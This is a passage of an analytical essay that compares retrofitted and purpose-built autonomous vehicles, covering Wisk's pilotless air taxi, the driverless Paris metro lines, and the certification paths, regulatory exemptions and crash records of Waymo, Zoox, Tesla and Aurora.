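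A new design makes it easier to show that no safeguard depends on a pilot. Engineers can go through the hazard list and give each entry a safeguard that works without one. For smoke, this might be a detector and a program that picks the nearest landing site. In an old aircraft, they would have to search another company's files for every place where the design relied on a pilot, for example to smell smoke. Even for a new design, the claim covers only the hazards that engineers have listed.

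Designing the whole system anew also makes it easier to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Designers can reserve separate places, wiring and power supplies for sensors and actuators (the devices that move the controls) before the structure is final. Wisk's *How Autonomous Flight Works* describes three flight computers that run in parallel and vote, so that two good ones can overrule a faulty one. Voting doesn't help if all three make the same mistake, so the company also points to differences between its hardware and software components.

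The third claim is that the aircraft can keep flying after something fails. Wisk's Generation 6 has twelve propellers and can continue safely with two of them stopped, according to Wisk's *You Have Questions, We Have Answers*. Suppose each propeller has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during an hour of flight (an invented figure). Some propeller would then fail about once in 830 hours. Three particular propellers would all fail in the same hour once in a trillion hours, and there are 220 ways to choose three out of twelve, so the aircraft would lose three or more about once in 4.5 billion hours. Fairly ordinary propellers would meet the airliner limit of one catastrophe per billion hours, but only if they fail independently. If one propeller failure in a million came from a battery fault or a flock of birds that stopped three at once, those failures alone would exceed the limit.

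Finally, designers can restrict the operational design domain, or change the surroundings, until their evidence covers the conditions of use. Wisk plans its routes in advance, with emergency landing sites along them. It has also built a landing pad at Hollister, California. According to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026), the company mounted its own radio transceivers on the pad and plans to land there without GPS and in little or no visibility. An aircraft that measures its position by radio doesn't have to recognise the pad in a camera image, and engineers can estimate the error of a radio measurement much more easily than that of a neural network. The pad then becomes part of the safety case, and the aircraft can't use its transceivers if it has to land somewhere else.

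A developer could also fly a converted Caravan on fixed routes, so the last claim isn't specific to new designs. Separate sensors and tolerance of failures are harder to add later. All of these choices reduce how much the developer must prove about a neural network in the safety case, sometimes to nothing, but they don't make the network itself easier to verify.

### Wisk's Generation 6

Most air taxi developers plan to start with a pilot on board, but Wisk left the stick and pedals out of its aircraft. A supervisor on the ground will watch up to three aircraft at a time, according to New Atlas' *Zero-pilot eVTOL pushes to achieve feat never done before*. The supervisor can send an aircraft to another landing site or order it to land immediately, but can't fly it.

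Wisk says its ground equipment will not be safety-critical, because the aircraft will check every command and no available command can make it behave unsafely. If the company can prove this, neither a lost data link nor a supervisor's mistake could cause a crash. That would greatly simplify the safety case, but the claim is hard to prove. For example, a supervisor might send an aircraft with a low battery to a distant pad because the near one is occupied. To refuse correctly, the software would have to predict how much energy the flight would take in that day's wind, and the aircraft would still need somewhere to land.

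The aircraft first flew on 16 December 2025, when it took off vertically, hovered and made some stabilised manoeuvres, according to details Wisk published that day. A second aircraft has since joined the tests. Ryan reported in *Second Wisk Gen 6 Aircraft Begins Flight Testing* that, when it joined, the tests had not yet included the change from hovering to flying on the wing. Test plans for the Hollister pad run to early 2028, and Wisk hopes to carry its first passenger before the end of the decade.

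Wisk has applied for a type certificate. *Certifying Autonomous Air Taxis*, an undated post by Comer, reported progress on the issue papers that set the certification basis (G-1) and the means of compliance (G-2). A former chief executive described the G-1 as "submitted" but, according to The Air Current, would not confirm whether it had passed the first of four stages. Wisk doesn't appear to have announced since then that the FAA has closed either paper.

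Archer Aviation, which is developing a piloted air taxi called Midnight, completed its purchase of Wisk and two other Boeing businesses on 1 December 2026. According to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026), Archer expects the acquired technology to speed up work on Midnight and two other aircraft. It is unclear whether Archer will also pay to certify Generation 6, since it would then have to take two different air taxis through certification. The Los Angeles Times' *Archer Aviation to acquire Boeing’s automated air taxi effort* (2026) reported that Boeing had put $450 million into Wisk in 2022 alone.

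### Rules or learning

Wisk's FAQ also says that the aircraft as a whole uses no machine learning. The company calls its flight computers "logic-driven". Comer told FLYING Magazine that she prefers the word "automated" to "autonomy", and that the Boeing 737 and Airbus A350 already have systems of this kind.

These descriptions come from Wisk, and nobody outside the company has published an inspection of the software. They are plausible because the design removes many of the tasks for which other developers train networks. An aircraft that follows stored routes to surveyed sites doesn't need to understand a street scene, but it does need to detect other aircraft. Wisk lists several independent sensing systems for this, which its general denial would also cover, but it doesn't explain how they tell an aircraft from a bird.

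The answer may change for later products. Boeing's *Archer to Shape Physical AI Future of Aerospace and Defense* (2026) announced that Archer would combine the software of Wisk and the other two businesses with ZEE, Archer's own AI model. If Generation 6 included a learned component, Wisk would lose its simplest argument for certification, which is that the autonomy is, as Comer described it, hardware and software with a well-defined path to approval.

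For now, Generation 6 can show whether a regulator will accept a new aircraft without a pilot, but not whether it will accept one with a learned component.

### Air taxis at the end of 2026

The FAA has not issued a type certificate for any electric vertical-takeoff air taxi, piloted or unpiloted. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that Uber's air taxi division originally expected services to begin in 2023. Joby, which bought the division, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and 2026.

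Joby's aircraft has a pilot, so its progress indicates how much work and money it takes to certify the airframe alone. By 30 October 2026, Joby had completed 83% of its work on the fourth of five certification stages and the FAA had completed 78% of its own, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* (2026). Work on the fifth stage had begun. Joby lost $211.8 million in the third quarter, though that figure also includes its passenger business and other projects. Wisk has to prove that a comparable airframe is safe, and also that its automation can safely do everything Joby leaves to the pilot.

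Part of the delay comes from the rules. An aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises on a wing fits neither the standards for aeroplanes nor those for helicopters, so the FAA assembles a certification basis for it from several sources. Electra, which is developing a nine-passenger hybrid-electric aeroplane for very short runways, could apply under Part 23, the existing rule for smaller aeroplanes, and had an agreed basis seven months later, according to Aerospace Innovations' *Electra Achieves FAA Certification Milestone for EL9 Ultra Short Aircraft*. Electra had talked to the FAA for years before applying, and the agreement is only the first step, but it suggests that certification goes faster when a new airframe fits an existing category.

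Removing the pilot takes an aircraft further outside the existing rules. FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* states that the agency has finished updating its regulations so that powered-lift aircraft, the category that includes these air taxis, can operate safely in US airspace. The agency's draft design standards for landing sites, published in October 2026, postpone coverage of aircraft with no pilot on board until after further research. Comer's post had claimed that Wisk's certification involves no more steps than that of its piloted rivals. In March 2026, however, Wisk announced that test flights in Texas would help the FAA with "critical regulatory gaps", and named airworthiness, ground risk and pilot certification. Both can be true if the steps are the same but some of the criteria are missing.

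Congress is considering a bill to speed this up. Under it, the FAA would have to set out publicly how it intends to make issue papers work better, according to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). Faster agreement on what to prove would help every developer of a new aircraft type, but developers would still have to produce the proof.

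### No history, and everything new

A new design has no service history, which is the most obvious objection to it. Wisk's five earlier generations made more than 1,750 test flights. Even if none had a failure and every aircraft was identical to Generation 6, those flights would show with 95% confidence only that failures are rarer than about one in 580 flights. Archer credits the three businesses it bought with nearly two million autonomous flight hours, but Wisk's test flights can account for very little of that. Most of the hours must come from Insitu's small military drones, which are poor evidence about an aircraft that carries passengers.

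Supporters of new designs can argue that an old aircraft's service record also loses much of its value when the pilot is removed. But a Caravan still has the record of its wings and engine, while Wisk has no such record and has to rely on tests instead.

Another objection is that a new design introduces more new interactions at once. An aircraft with ten systems has 45 pairs of systems that might affect each other. A retrofit that adds two systems to eight old ones creates 17 new pairs, while in a new aircraft all 45 are new. Some problems also arise only when three systems interact. For example, the collision-avoidance software might command a sharp turn just as the aircraft is changing from hover to wing-borne flight with its batteries nearly empty, and the systems involved could all be working as designed.

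Comer proposes keeping the systems separate, testing each one and then testing the connections between them. Designers who start afresh can keep those connections few, which someone working on a forty-year-old aircraft can't. She also wants to try the most dangerous cases in simulation to supplement flight tests. That is sensible, but a simulator can reveal only interactions that follow from what its makers put into it. Some of the other interactions will appear in service, with passengers on board, unless the first operations are small and carefully limited.

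### Two metro lines in Paris

Driverless metros have a much longer record than air taxis. Conventional signalling software controls the trains, so that record is evidence about automation but not about learning. In Paris, the metro operator RATP built one line to run without drivers and converted another.

Line 14 opened in October 1998 with automatic trains and with doors along the platform edges. Its engineers wrote the safety-critical software from a mathematical specification and proved that the code met it. They could do so because the problem is small. A train can't steer, equipment along the line reports where each train is, and nobody else should be on the track. The main rule is to keep each train's stopping distance shorter than the gap ahead. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

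*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A train travelling at 20 metres per second, with a one-second reaction time and braking at 1 metre per second squared, needs 220 metres to stop. Engineers can check a stopping-distance rule like this for every speed and every position on the line. If something goes wrong, the train can usually stop and wait.

Line 1 is the oldest line in Paris and was the busiest when RATP set out to automate it. Its trains had driven themselves between stations since 1972, with a driver in the cab. According to Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1*, removing the driver still required new trains, new signalling, platform doors, building work to fit the doors, new telecommunications and negotiations with the staff. The feasibility study dates from 2003, and the last trains with drivers left the line at the end of 2012. RATP couldn't close the line, so its contractors worked at night,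 and driverless trains ran among trains with drivers for about a year.

The doors replaced one of the driver's main safety duties, watching for people on the track. But a passenger could now be caught between the closed platform doors and the train, with no driver to notice. The line's managing director told ITS International that the operator could not accept this risk and had to invent something to deal with it. Such a hazard arises from combining the old line with the new equipment, so an analysis that examines them separately can easily miss it.

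RATP had already run the driverless Line 14 for years when it began converting Line 1, and Human Transit's *Paris* considers that order sensible. RATP showed how to run trains without drivers on a new line, where nothing had to be undone, and then installed the same kind of system on the old one. By the end, little of the original Line 1 remained apart from the tunnels and stations. The conversion succeeded because RATP replaced the surroundings as well as the driver, and in that respect it was closer to a new design than to Merlin's addition of servos and computers.

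### Obstacles on an open track

Railways can't close off thousands of kilometres of main line with barriers like platform doors, so a driverless train there has to detect hazards such as traffic at level crossings, fallen trees, trespassers and cattle. Developers generally use neural networks for this. A new train can carry better sensors in better positions, but it has to detect the same hazards as an old one.

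Detecting a person on the track in time to stop is hard because trains need so much distance to brake. A train at 160 kilometres per hour that reacts in one second and decelerates at 0.9 metres per second squared needs about 1,140 metres to stop. At that range, a person half a metre wide covers less than two pixels in a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels over 60 degrees. A lens with a narrower field of view helps on straight track but not round a bend. Human drivers often can't stop in time either, so regulators have to decide whether the network must prevent such collisions or only do as well as a driver. Matching a driver is a much easier standard to meet, but it requires first measuring how well drivers do.

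The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, studied how to prove that such a system is safe enough for a driverless regional train. It produced methods for testing the networks and building the safety argument, but not an approved train. The computer scientists Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska reached a more encouraging result for slow freight trains. They combined three detection modules, each with two channels, and calculated that the hazard rate could be acceptable in certain settings. Low speed shortens the distance at which the sensors must work. The calculation also assumes that the three modules fail independently, and this is as hard to show for a new train as for an old one.

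## What do robotaxis show about the two paths?

Robotaxi companies already use neural networks to detect people and obstacles on an open route, a task that driverless trains have yet to master. Three of these companies reached driverless service in different ways, so their records might seem to offer a comparison between adding autonomy to an existing design and designing anew.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, fitted sensors and computers to production cars, mainly the electric Jaguar I-Pace. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 and expanded city by city. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, built a new vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. It drives equally well in either direction, and its four passengers face each other. Tesla began with driver assistance in the cars it sells. In June 2025 it opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, using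 ordinary Model Y cars with an employee on board, and in September 2026 it added the Cybercab, a two-seater without driver's controls.

Most of the driving is learned in all three. Zoox, like Waymo, uses trained networks to detect other road users and predict their movements.

### What the federal standards check

The FMVSS cover a vehicle's equipment, not its driving. FMVSS 135, for example, requires a brake pedal, and FMVSS 111 covers mirrors and the rear-view display. Waymo's version of the I-Pace keeps this equipment, so the company needed no federal approval before it removed the human driver.

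Under the FMVSS, a manufacturer could certify a robotaxi built from a production car, with a steering wheel, mirrors and software that misses one pedestrian in a hundred, but not one with excellent software and no brake pedal. The rules are therefore a poor test of AI safety, because they can admit a car that drives badly and exclude one that drives well, depending on equipment that neither computer uses. Regulators wrote them to make cars brake properly and protect people in a crash, not to test AI, and they still serve that original purpose.

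A manufacturer whose vehicle doesn't meet federal safety standards can ask NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, for a temporary exemption. The law allows one on four grounds, and NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest. Zoox applied on the ground that meeting the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements of the Federal* (2026).

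### Four years to get one exemption

In July 2022 Zoox announced that its vehicle met every applicable standard, rather than asking for an exemption. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records what followed. The agency demanded the basis for this claim in September 2022, opened an inquiry in March 2023 and inspected two of the vehicles. In December 2024 it sent Zoox a report listing several apparent violations. Zoox then applied for a narrower exemption for demonstrations, and NHTSA granted it in August 2025 on condition that Zoox remove or cover all statements that the vehicles complied.

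That exemption allowed free rides. Later the same month, Zoox applied for relief from parts of eight standards so that it could run a commercial service. NHTSA (2026) granted the relief from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The agency is also rewriting most of those standards.

| Standard | Subject | Latest announced stage of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 103 and 104 | Windscreen defrosting, wiping and washing | Proposed |
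| 108 | Lights and reflectors | Proposed in October 2026 |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Planned |
| 135 | Brakes | Proposed |
| 201 and 208 | Protecting occupants in a crash | Planned, for sun visors and warning labels |
| 205 | Window glass | Not on NHTSA's July list |

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* gives Zoox's deployment limit as 2,500 vehicles "annually for two years", which matches Zoox's request for up to 2,500 in each 12-month period. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* also counts 2,500 in each year, but ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives the limit as 2,500 over the full two years.

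NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems exceed the performance that the waived standards require, but that the agency still wanted to "make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately" (Carrier Management, 2026). The two judgements need different evidence. Engineers can measure on a test track how quickly a vehicle brakes, whether or not it has a pedal, but whether it will brake for a child who runs out between parked cars depends on the learned software.

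NHTSA deals with the driving through conditions. It issues what it calls operational authorizations, which it can widen as the technology improves. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists the main ones:

- trained remote assistants must be available at all times;
- the vehicles may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight;
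- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and report every month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations;
- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization, and can order every vehicle to stop if it sees an imminent danger.

The federal government thus has far more control over Zoox's driving than over Waymo's because Zoox's vehicle has no brake pedal, even though a pedal has nothing to do with how well the software drives. The conditions might suit any new robotaxi, including a converted one, since they limit the ODD at first and give the regulator information about errors that didn't cause a crash. But they are a way to supervise the vehicle in service, not a test that the software passed beforehand.

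Some state rules are also written for vehicles with a driver. Zoox (2025) asked California's utilities commission, which licenses passenger carriers, to waive parts of a 19-point vehicle inspection because its robotaxi lacks some of the equipment that inspectors must check.

### Tesla certifies the Cybercab itself

Tesla has taken the route that Zoox abandoned. It certified that the Cybercab meets all the standards, although the vehicle has no brake pedal, gas pedal, steering wheel or mirrors, according to NHTSA, as quoted by WardsAuto. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to Malay Mail's *Tesla’s Cybercab hits the road* (2026).

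NHTSA is examining the data and processes behind the certification, and in particular whether Tesla decided that some standards don't apply to an automated vehicle. Tesla has a commercial reason to avoid an exemption. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that Tesla plans to build Cybercabs by the millions and that an exemption would limit production.

Tesla's apparent position makes some sense, since a mirror is useless in a car that nobody drives. But if manufacturers could skip every requirement they considered pointless, self-certification would mean very little. NHTSA holds that the existing standards stay in force until it changes them, and its findings against Zoox suggest that Tesla may have difficulty. The two vehicles differ, though, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a result.

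Neither outcome would show whether the Cybercab drives safely. A violation might concern only a missing mirror, and a valid certificate would not include evidence of how often the software runs a red light.

### When the obstacles go

The proposed changes would remove much of the dispute. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to let robotaxis operate without a brake pedal, and on 26 October it published a proposal on vehicle lighting. According to Tesla Mag (2026), the lighting proposal would require hand controls for indicators, hazard lights and headlight dipping only in vehicles with manual driving controls. It would also allow automated vehicles to carry cyan lights so other road users can recognise them. The public can comment until 25 November, and the proposal has no effect until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

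NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished. A company could then sell as many purpose-built robotaxis as it wanted, as it already can with converted cars. That would correct half of the mismatch, because a vehicle with good software would no longer be rejected for lacking a pedal. But both kinds of vehicle would still comply even if their software were bad, and NHTSA could no longer attach conditions like those it set for Zoox to new vehicles that comply.

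NHTSA plans to fill this gap with the first federal performance standards for automated driving. It is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to collect data for them, and Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration. NHTSA hopes to finish several of the equipment changes within months, so the equipment rules may stop screening vehicles well before the new standards exist. In the meantime, the agency would rely on crash reports, investigations and recalls. NHTSA told Reason that manufacturers will certify their own vehicles under the new standards, so an outside review before service is unlikely even then.

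### Trucks and warning triangles

Retrofits can run into rules for drivers too. Under US trucking rules, when a truck stops on a highway, its driver must put out three warning devices within ten minutes, at set distances from the truck. Aurora adds its driving system to trucks from established makers. It can keep every pedal and mirror in those trucks, but when they run without a driver, nobody is there to put out the warning devices.

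In 2023, Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, refused in December 2024 (FMCSA, 2024). According to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*, one reason was that approaching drivers might see the back of the trailer before the beacons at the front, and the evidence about this was inconclusive. FMCSA also found that the request was too broad and lacked adequate monitoring.

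Aurora sued but dropped the case after receiving temporary permission in October 2025. On 7 October 2026, FMCSA granted a five-year exemption that other companies can use if they notify the agency and meet its conditions. The beacons must start within five minutes, and companies must report within five days any crash that involves the beacons' required use, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles with flashing* (2026).

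Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026) describes the evidence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, with their beacons on for almost ten hours in total. The beacons didn't fail, and no truck crashed while they were on. By the 3/*p* rule, ten crash-free hours show with 95% confidence only that crashes are rarer than about one per three hours of beacon use. Studies of how other drivers react provided far better evidence. Drivers began to brake or change lanes further from the truck when they saw beacons than when they saw triangles.

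The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, objected that the lights could fail or the truck could end up on its side. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light*, FMCSA replied that triangles fall over too, and that it had no data showing that beacons failed more often. The comparison is reasonable, but a lack of data about rare failures is weak support for either method. The required backup power supply should help if the lights fail, but not if the truck overturns.

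The exemption shows how a developer can replace one of a driver's duties with equipment that engineers can test separately. It provides no evidence about Aurora's learned perception. A House bill would address the perception system more directly by requiring a safety case for automated trucks, but Baker Donelson reports that such legislation appears to have stalled in Congress.

As with Merlin's aircraft, the original manufacturer's continuing influence over the modified product has also been a problem for Aurora. Aurora started driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck maker Paccar, according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption*. It has since resumed driverless operation. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that Aurora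 expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest public record of the three robotaxi companies. Waymo (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The company counts crashes regardless of who caused them, which avoids arguments about blame.

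The percentages are uncertain because serious crashes are rare, even among human drivers. Waymo's data page reports 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of about 50. If crashes happen independently and the human figure is exact, a count of three gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82 to 99% for the reduction. Even the low end is a large improvement. However, the interval doesn't account for error in the human figure, which may matter more than chance.

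Waymo's record is still too short to show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo's cars have driven fewer miles than that. The calculation also uses the national death rate, which differs from the rate on city streets, and Waymo changed its software many times while its cars drove those miles.

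Waymo did this analysis itself, though parts of it have been peer reviewed. An outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded nonprofit. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) took automated vehicles' crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from state police databases. The study covered about 50 million miles driven by Waymo and 222 billion driven by humans in the same places and periods, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would typically report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

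The reduction in crashes with injuries was 81%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is almost the same as Waymo's own figure, which is reassuring because Teoh and colleagues had no stake in the result. But both analyses rely on crashes that Waymo reported, so any error in those reports would affect both.

The 68% figure is less certain because Waymo must report minor bumps that human drivers often don't. Analysts must therefore judge which of Waymo's crashes a person would have reported, and if they wrongly excluded half of those crashes, the true reduction would be 36%. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that inconsistent reporting may explain some of the variation among cities. In Austin, Waymo had 4% more crashes, but this result rests on relatively few miles because Waymo was only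 starting there during the study, which covered crashes through the end of 2024.

Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the same system might not do as well elsewhere.

### Errors that crash rates miss

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. This error is dangerous, but no matter how often cars make it, it doesn't add to the crash rate unless they hit something.

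In July 2026, Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke. Carrier Management reports that robotaxis have also driven into construction zones and stopped on flooded roads.

These failures are similar in converted and purpose-built vehicles. Smoke, for example, is hard to detect whether or not the vehicle has a steering wheel, because it is rare in training data and looks different from solid obstacles. The FMVSS would not have caught any of these failures. A new design may cope better with broken equipment, but the publicly known problems mostly concern how the software interpreted a situation or what it did next.

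### Zoox and Tesla have much less evidence

Zoox has carried more than half a million people, but passenger counts are a poor substitute for miles driven. If each of its 105 vehicles drove an assumed 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would need 42 years to match Waymo's 220 million miles. With 2,500 vehicles, it would need less than two years.

The exemption's limit thus slows the collection of evidence about rare crashes, though it also limits the harm if the vehicles drive badly. If the fleet grew rapidly to that limit, it would soon drive farther than the distance covered by any clean record from the small fleet, since 2,500 vehicles would travel as far in 15 days as 105 do in a year.

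Tesla had 970 robotaxis on the Texas register on 25 October, including 463 Cybercabs, according to Tesla Mag. The company's cars have driven a great many miles under supervision, but this record measures how the car and its driver perform together. Neither Tesla nor Zoox appears to have published as detailed a comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers as Waymo has.

Analysts who want to make one themselves need prompt and complete crash reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an inquiry after the agency found many reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Late reports can make a recent period look safer than it was. IIHS also wants better federal monitoring of automated vehicles, and the Office of Senator Markey complained in its June letter of "dangerous gaps" in NHTSA's data.

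NHTSA's investigation of how Tesla's supervised system performs in glare, dust and fog also matters for the Cybercab. Newsday reports that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while other developers add lidar or radar. A supervised car can warn its driver, even if late, but a Cybercab has no driver, so its software has to detect that its view is poor and stop somewhere safe. The investigation doesn't show that the Cybercab's software fails at this, since Tesla may have changed it.

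### Why the records can't settle the question

Even with perfect reports, the difference between two fleets' crash rates would combine the effects of everything that differs between them.

| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Production cars that keep driver's controls | Purpose-built, no controls | Production cars, and Cybercabs without controls |
| Main ODD | Mapped areas of several cities | Parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco | Parts of Texas |
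| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Public crash evidence | Company analysis and an outside study | Crash reports, with a small fleet | Crash reports, some of them late |

If Waymo's crash rate turned out to be half of Tesla's, the cause could be lidar, easier streets, better training data or more cautious expansion, so we would have no reason to credit the converted Jaguar. Comparing Waymo with Zoox removes some of the differences, because both operate in San Francisco and use similar types of sensor. But their software differs, and software probably matters more than seating or pedals.

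Tesla's own fleet is a better comparison. The company runs production cars and Cybercabs in the same state, with the same kind of sensors and presumably much of the same software. If it sent both models at random to the same streets at the same times of day, a difference in crash rates would be fairly good evidence that the vehicle itself affects safety.

Comparing the safety of the Cybercabs and the production cars would still take time. Suppose that 460 of each averaged 50,000 miles a year, and that the production cars had injury crashes at the rate Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers. The production cars would have about 18 such crashes in a year, and the Cybercabs would have about nine if they were twice as safe. But a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in eight even if the two vehicles were equally safe, so a year's results would be suggestive at best. Analysts would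 also need each model's mileage, which the federal crash reports don't include.
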